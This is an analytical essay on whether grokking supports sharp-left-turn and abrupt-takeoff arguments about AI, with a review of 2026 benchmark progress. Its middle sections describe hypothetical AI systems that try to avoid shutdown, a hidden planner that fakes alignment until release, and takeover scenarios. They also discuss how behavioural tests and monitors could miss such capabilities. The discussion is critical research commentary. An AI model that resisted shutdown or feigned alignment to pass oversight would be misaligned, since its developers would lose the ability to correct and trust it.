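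In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they tested the models' grammar on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In each pair, one phrase carries the grammatical contrast, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". The pair counted as exposed if either version of that phrase had appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

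On five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-weight model, trained with three random seeds, reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before it did on unexposed pairs. Random divisions of the pairs into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce the lag. The difference in log-probability between the two sentences in each pair mostly rose over the same period as accuracy, so the improvement wasn't just a product of right-or-wrong scoring. The overall training loss fell smoothly and did not show when each pattern was improving, as expected under the many-transitions conjecture.

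The lag looks real, but its cause is less clear. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words sooner whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. Random divisions can't rule this out. The five patterns are also what remained after selection. Only six of the benchmark's 67 sets of sentences met the conditions for measuring a lag, and Muckatira and colleagues dropped one of those six from their main analysis because it showed no lag.

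Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue of grokking because it only partly matches the original definition. Accuracy does rise first on familiar material. But the unexposed pairs are new only in their exact wording, since the model has been trained on other sentences that follow the same grammatical rules, and 80% accuracy on a two-way choice is well below the near-perfect memorization that precedes grokking.

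Li, Fan and Zhou studied a much larger model, OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights, in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025). They compared ten copies of the model, saved during pretraining, on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. To measure generalization, they briefly trained each copy to follow instructions and then tested it on benchmarks.

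They found no grokking in the model as a whole. Texts reached low loss at different times, and benchmark scores also improved at different times. But when they matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model learned later. They call this local grokking.

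The evidence for a sudden jump here is weak. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the point in training after which the model consistently got them right, and this grouping partly accounts for the steep rise at that point. Ten copies of the model are also too few to distinguish a jump from a climb that lasts a tenth of the training run. Muckatira and colleagues add that the extra round of training makes it unclear how much of the effect comes from pretraining.

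Li and colleagues also use "memorized" in a different sense from the original experiments. They acknowledge that in a single pass, the loss on a text can become low before the model has reached that text. In the original experiments, a low loss on unseen text would count as generalization. Their study still supports the looser claim that a model's abilities can keep improving after its training loss has flattened.

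Pretraining may come to resemble the classic grokking experiment more closely if developers run short of text and repeat what they have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents grokking as a reason to hope that extra training on the same data could move models from memorization to understanding. Its example is small algorithmic tasks, where the delay before generalization is longest when there is just enough data to learn the rule. Web-scale text contains many rules, and each presumably takes a different amount of data to learn, so a single delayed jump across all of them seems unlikely.

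### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

The clearest recent jumps in language models come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for success. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on the game Manufactoria. The model has to write a small program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers rewrote the game in a new programming language so that the model couldn't have already seen solutions.

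On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, failed every problem even when given 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed because the model never produced one. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Its success rate then rose sharply, and it eventually solved the whole family.

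All-or-nothing scoring makes this curve steeper, as it does for ten-token answers. But here the scoring is also part of the cause, because the model learns from differences in reward between its attempts at the same problem. It learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. With 768 attempts per step, a success rate of 0.1% gives fewer than one success per step on average, while a rate of 10% gives about 77. As the model succeeds more often, it therefore gets more of the signal that leads to further success. Re-scoring the answers afterwards wouldn't make the learning itself less abrupt.

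Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but the plateau is in the training reward itself. The model was failing on its training problems too, so the result lacks the delay between memorization and generalization that made grokking interesting. Kaarel and Dmitry noticed that they used the word differently, Dmitry for any sudden improvement in generalization and Kaarel only for one that comes long after memorization. The puzzle result fits Dmitry's sense.

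The jumps also had limits. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit didn't help, and the model never solved any of them. In a second experiment, on programs that simulate bouncing balls, the success rate in training jumped to about 70% near step 200. The trained model solved 60 to 70% of the problems in some new combinations of skills it had learned separately, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution.

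Whether such jumps occur seems to depend on the mix of training problems. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen et al., 2026) analyses a simplified transformer that can already perform single steps and has to learn to chain them. Because it is rewarded only for the final answer, it learns almost nothing from long chains alone. If the training problems include chains of many lengths, each only moderately longer than the last, success on one length makes the next learnable and progress is smooth. If the lengths are far apart, the model stalls for a long time before its performance jumps.

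They saw the same pattern when they trained a model to multiply numbers. The model moved steadily from easy to hard problems when the training set covered a full range of digit lengths. When it included only a few widely spaced lengths, the model made no progress on the harder problems for long periods, then either improved suddenly or stayed stuck. Developers usually train on problems of mixed difficulty, which should favour smooth progress, except on tasks much harder than anything else in the mixture. An average score could easily miss a jump on those tasks. Sun and colleagues make this point about benchmarks that pool many problems, and recommend separately tracking the problems a model can't yet solve at all.

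## Grokking in sharp-left-turn and takeoff arguments

A sudden gain in ability would be most dangerous if it were large and also broke the methods that keep an AI safe. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, calls this scenario the sharp left turn. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argues that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its good behaviour will turn out to have been shallow at the same moment.

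Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company that trains its systems in video games. The systems learn to follow objectives written in English, let designated operators remove them from a game, and answer moral dilemmas well, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes much more capable outside its training environments and starts trying to avoid shutdown.

Soares argues that many kinds of training produce the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, so capable systems converge on them. These ways of thinking don't determine what a system tries to achieve, and he sees no comparable process that would bring its aims closer to what the developers want. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but once humans could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms to prevent pregnancy.

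Grokking plays no part in this argument. Its possible relevance is easier to see once the scenario is split into separate claims, as other alignment researchers later did:

- **Capabilities generalize far**, to many domains in which nobody trained the AI. In stronger, optional versions, this happens in all domains at once, or in a discrete transition.
- **Alignment methods that used to work fail** during the change.
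- **Humans can't intervene**, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't fix the problem.

They explain a discrete transition by a capability overhang, in which existing abilities stay unused until one missing ingredient arrives. An AI might improve steadily at many skills while one weakness keeps it from making full use of them. If it then came to understand that it was an AI in training, and how that training worked, it could suddenly use everything else it knew. This mechanism doesn't depend on grokking either.

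### A planner inside the network

The fullest attempt to connect the two subjects is *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, which a writer using the pseudonym orthonormal posted in December 2022. A mesa-optimizer is a part of a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal the developers trained for. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train an AI by reinforcement learning until it has memorized the best action for every situation it meets. They then keep training it, with some regularization that favours simplicity.
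2. A circuit that notices regularities and makes plans could be much simpler than all those memorized actions.
3. Training hands control to the planner wherever its choices match the memorized ones and the switch makes the network simpler. That is the case when

   complexity of the memorized actions > complexity of the planner + complexity of specifying when to use it

4. A better planner matches the memorized actions in more situations and so gains more control.
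5. Training has selected the planner only for matching those actions, so its preferences about anything else are arbitrary.
6. If the planner is far better than what it replaced, it has capacity to spare. It may work out how training selects it, and act as if it shared the developers' goal until they release the product.

Grokking is some evidence that simpler circuits displace memorization. Varma and colleagues showed that weight decay shifts strength towards the more efficient circuit once the training set is large enough. But their experiments give no reason to think that a planner would be the more efficient circuit, since it also needs a model of the world, which takes up weights.

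The argument is weaker as a case for a sudden jump. The planner takes over one set of situations at a time, which could be gradual. The change is abrupt only if the planner is far better than what it replaces, and the post bases that assumption on an analogy with human culture. According to the post, humans are nearly the least intelligent species that could build on knowledge from earlier generations, and even that much intelligence was enough to transform what they could do.

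The post also says that larger models and more data make grokking stronger and faster. But small networks trained on arithmetic show hardly any grokking when they have ample data.

Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the modular addition study with Nanda, replied in the comments that grokking doesn't provide a mechanism for mesa-optimizers, because the set-ups that produce it are "materially different" from language-model training. Chan thinks grokking hints that, more generally, simple solutions that generalize often exist but don't work until many parts of the network line up, as the two halves of an induction head must.

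Chan also points out that nearly every version of the story that an optimizer beats memorization by being simpler came before Nanda's work on grokking. The worry about hidden planners would be about as strong if nobody had discovered grokking.

### What grokking can support

Of the claims that make up the sharp left turn, grokking bears mainly on the optional one about a discrete transition.

Grokking in small networks doesn't show capabilities spreading to new domains. The test items are held-out entries from the same table the network was trained on, and a network that has grokked addition modulo 113 can't do anything else. The same limit applies to the analogy in *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, in which an AI memorizes the night skies of 10,000 star systems, discovers Kepler's laws, and can then predict the skies of a system it has never seen. This is real generalization, but only within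 astronomy, whereas Soares's scenario requires an AI that goes on to master bioengineering.

There is also little sign that separate skills arrive together. The network that learned five-digit addition acquired one digit of the answer after another.

Grokking provides no evidence that alignment would fail either. A network that adds numbers has no aims that could go wrong, and grokking moves it towards the rule the experimenters wanted. Grokking does show that two very different mechanisms can produce the same perfect behaviour in training and that the balance between them can shift unseen, as the scenario requires. In the ungrokking experiment, the network shifted away from the intended rule. But that made it less capable, whereas a sharp left turn requires an AI to become more capable and less aligned at the same time.

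People disagree about whether that combination is likely, and grokking can't settle the question. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* contrasts Soares's view with the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Byrnes attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people supervise it, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

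Soares's evolutionary example is also disputed. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that learning within lifetimes involved billions of times more optimization than genetic evolution did, but almost all of the results were lost when each individual died. In his account, progress accelerated once people could pass on what they had learned, without any sudden improvement in the learners. If Pope is right, the case for a discrete transition loses its best example, and a network that learns one table is too narrow to replace it.

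### Monitoring and concealment

Whether humans could intervene depends partly on how much warning they would get. Nanda's network supports two opposite views of this.

The circuit took some 8,000 epochs to form before test loss fell, so on the hopeful view, anyone with the right measurement could have seen the change coming. If dangerous abilities develop in the same way, developers could look for them before they show up in behaviour. One proposal for language models is to write out examples of a worrying behaviour, such as deceiving a user, and measure the probability that successively larger models assign to them. A steady rise would indicate that the behaviour was likely to appear, but not when it would appear.

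One problem with that proposal is that probabilities tend to change smoothly whether or not an ability is about to jump, so a smooth rise may not distinguish the dangerous cases. In one plot from Wei and colleagues, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together, and separated only in models trained with more than about 10²² arithmetic operations. Rising probability for a deceptive reply might therefore mean only that the model was getting better at writing plausible replies of any kind. It is also unclear which probability to track for an ability such as hacking a computer's firmware, which takes many steps and can succeed in many ways.

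On the worrying view, a behavioural test would have missed the circuit growing in Nanda's network during those 8,000 epochs, because the test curve stayed flat.

Such tests can also miss an ability that a model already has, so a low score doesn't show that the ability is absent. On a logic puzzle called Web of Lies, Google's PaLM models of every size scored about 50%, no better than guessing, when asked for the answer directly. When the same models were prompted to reason step by step, the smallest still scored about 45%, but the largest scored nearly 100%.

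Both views describe Nanda's network accurately. The hopeful view is useful in practice only if you know beforehand what to measure, and the early-warning signals developed since then give little indication of when a jump will come. But the problem may be smaller for complex abilities than the worrying view implies. If deception needs many circuits, it should develop more smoothly than modular addition, and weak or clumsy attempts should appear before competent ones.

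Soares expects little useful warning before the turn, and thinks AIs will score better and better on alignment tests until then, which will build "a false sense of security".

Developmental interpretability is a research programme based on the hopeful view. Its researchers study how structure forms during training instead of analysing only the finished network, and they treat abrupt transitions as the most informative moments to examine. One of their main tools is the learning coefficient, λ. Take all the weight settings close to a given solution whose loss is within a small amount ε of that solution's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume they occupy shrinks roughly as

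volume ∝ ε^λ

Cutting ε to a tenth therefore divides the volume by about 10^λ. A low λ means that many nearby weight settings work almost as well, so the solution is simple in the sense that it doesn't need every weight to be precise. If λ changes while accuracy stays flat, the network is probably reorganizing.

Researchers in the programme regard training and test performance as lagging indicators. In small networks that must represent more features than they have neurons, a transition seems to show up earlier in λ. The researchers don't yet know whether it shows up early enough to catch a structure as it begins to form. They guess that the information needed to understand a new structure is available at the transition, so they may not need to catch the beginning. This information would help explain what a network had just learned, but it would be less useful to a developer who wanted to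 stop training before the network learned it.

### From a training run to a takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out the best-known version of the view that takeoff will be continuous in 2018. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, because before any transformative AI arrives, a somewhat worse version will already be changing the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expects a sharper break, in which an AI could cross a critical threshold and become dangerous before AI has had much economic effect. Both formed their views before grokking became widely known.

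Soares, who sides with Yudkowsky, describes a typical exchange. Critics say that before a small team could build an AI capable of killing everyone, a larger actor such as a state would have a slightly weaker one and could use it to keep any single AI from taking over. Soares replies that natural selection also worked continuously, yet the arrival of humans "sharply kinked" the curves for measures such as airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity, in which humans with machines far outdo other animals.

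*Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff*, a short online post, argues that a small input could be enough to start AI takeoff, because takeoff begins when machines have enough ability to generalize, and this ability is "lumpy", meaning that a small input sometimes brings a large gain. The post cites grokking, people's "aha" moments and the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence that learning is lumpy within a single domain. It relies on the difference between chimpanzees and humans to extend the claim to all domains, so grokking supports only the claim about single domains.

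A commenter objected that grokking only looks sudden because of the plot's logarithmic axis, which is largely true of the division run.

An abrupt jump within one training run would produce a jump between released systems only if the ability depended on just a few circuits, and the older model finished training before the transition and the newer one after it. Induction heads, for example, form early in training, so successive models all have them and their formation causes no jump between releases.

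Nobody could release a model of intermediate ability in the meantime, either, which is a demanding condition when releases are frequent. ARC Prize's *Results*, a leaderboard from the organization behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, has 38 entries dated between 9 June and 20 November 2026, or about one every four days. Many are smaller or cheaper models that fill in the range below the leaders.

Gradual learning can look like a jump to the public if a developer trains a model for months and releases only the finished version, because all the progress appears on one day. Abrupt learning during training is neither necessary nor sufficient for an abrupt change between releases.

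### Measured progress in 2026

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a discontinuity over calendar time by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. AI Impacts has not found a convincing argument that a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than in technologies in general, where the rate is very low, though it considers the question open.

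Two records of progress in 2026 look very different by this measure. Both compare finished models and don't track how suddenly each model learned, so neither measures grokking.

The steeper record comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people playing for the first time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified scores at the launch in March and in early July. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, except the November score, which comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The last column shows each score divided by its distance from 100%.

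| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score on the standard set-up | Score ÷ distance from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | best at launch | 0.51% | 0.005 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 0.08 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 3.8 |

Between March and early July, the score rose by about 2 points a month. It went from 7.78% to 62.7% in eight weeks, which would have taken more than two years at the earlier pace. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "noticeable step-function change".

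But linear extrapolation is unreliable for a score that starts near zero and can't exceed 100%. The ratio in the last column, which allows for both limits, grew about 16-fold from March to early July and then about another 20-fold by September. By that measure, the eight weeks brought just under four months of progress at the earlier rate. The same scores can therefore be read as either a two-year jump or a doubling of speed, depending on the method of extrapolation. AI Impacts acknowledges that choosing the method is a matter of judgment.

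Some of the largest gains on ARC-AGI-3 involved no learning. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's score by changing two settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). One let the model keep its earlier reasoning between turns, and the other condensed long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a similar set-up and 62.7% without it.

Zeng and colleagues went further with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% on the public games. They had it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. The score rose to 95.35% with the same weights. Some of the gain came from replaying games where it had scored below 80, using more reasoning, and keeping the better result. This is much closer to a capability overhang than to grokking. The model already had most of the abilities it needed but lacked a good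 way to keep track of what it had learned about each game.

Progress looks steadier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research organization that maintains it, finds that the record score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record from GPT-6 Astra's 169 to 174. A five-point gain takes about four months at the usual rate, but this one took a little over two. Even this small lead over the trend is uncertain, because Lee gives Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

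A record score also doesn't mean a model can replace a skilled worker. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The bigger break in the index is a change in slope. Epoch AI estimates that the record rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The rate changed roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. Someone who had extrapolated the old slope would have been about 18 points too low by November 2026, which is more than two years of progress at the old rate. The change in slope would have caused this error without any sudden jump.
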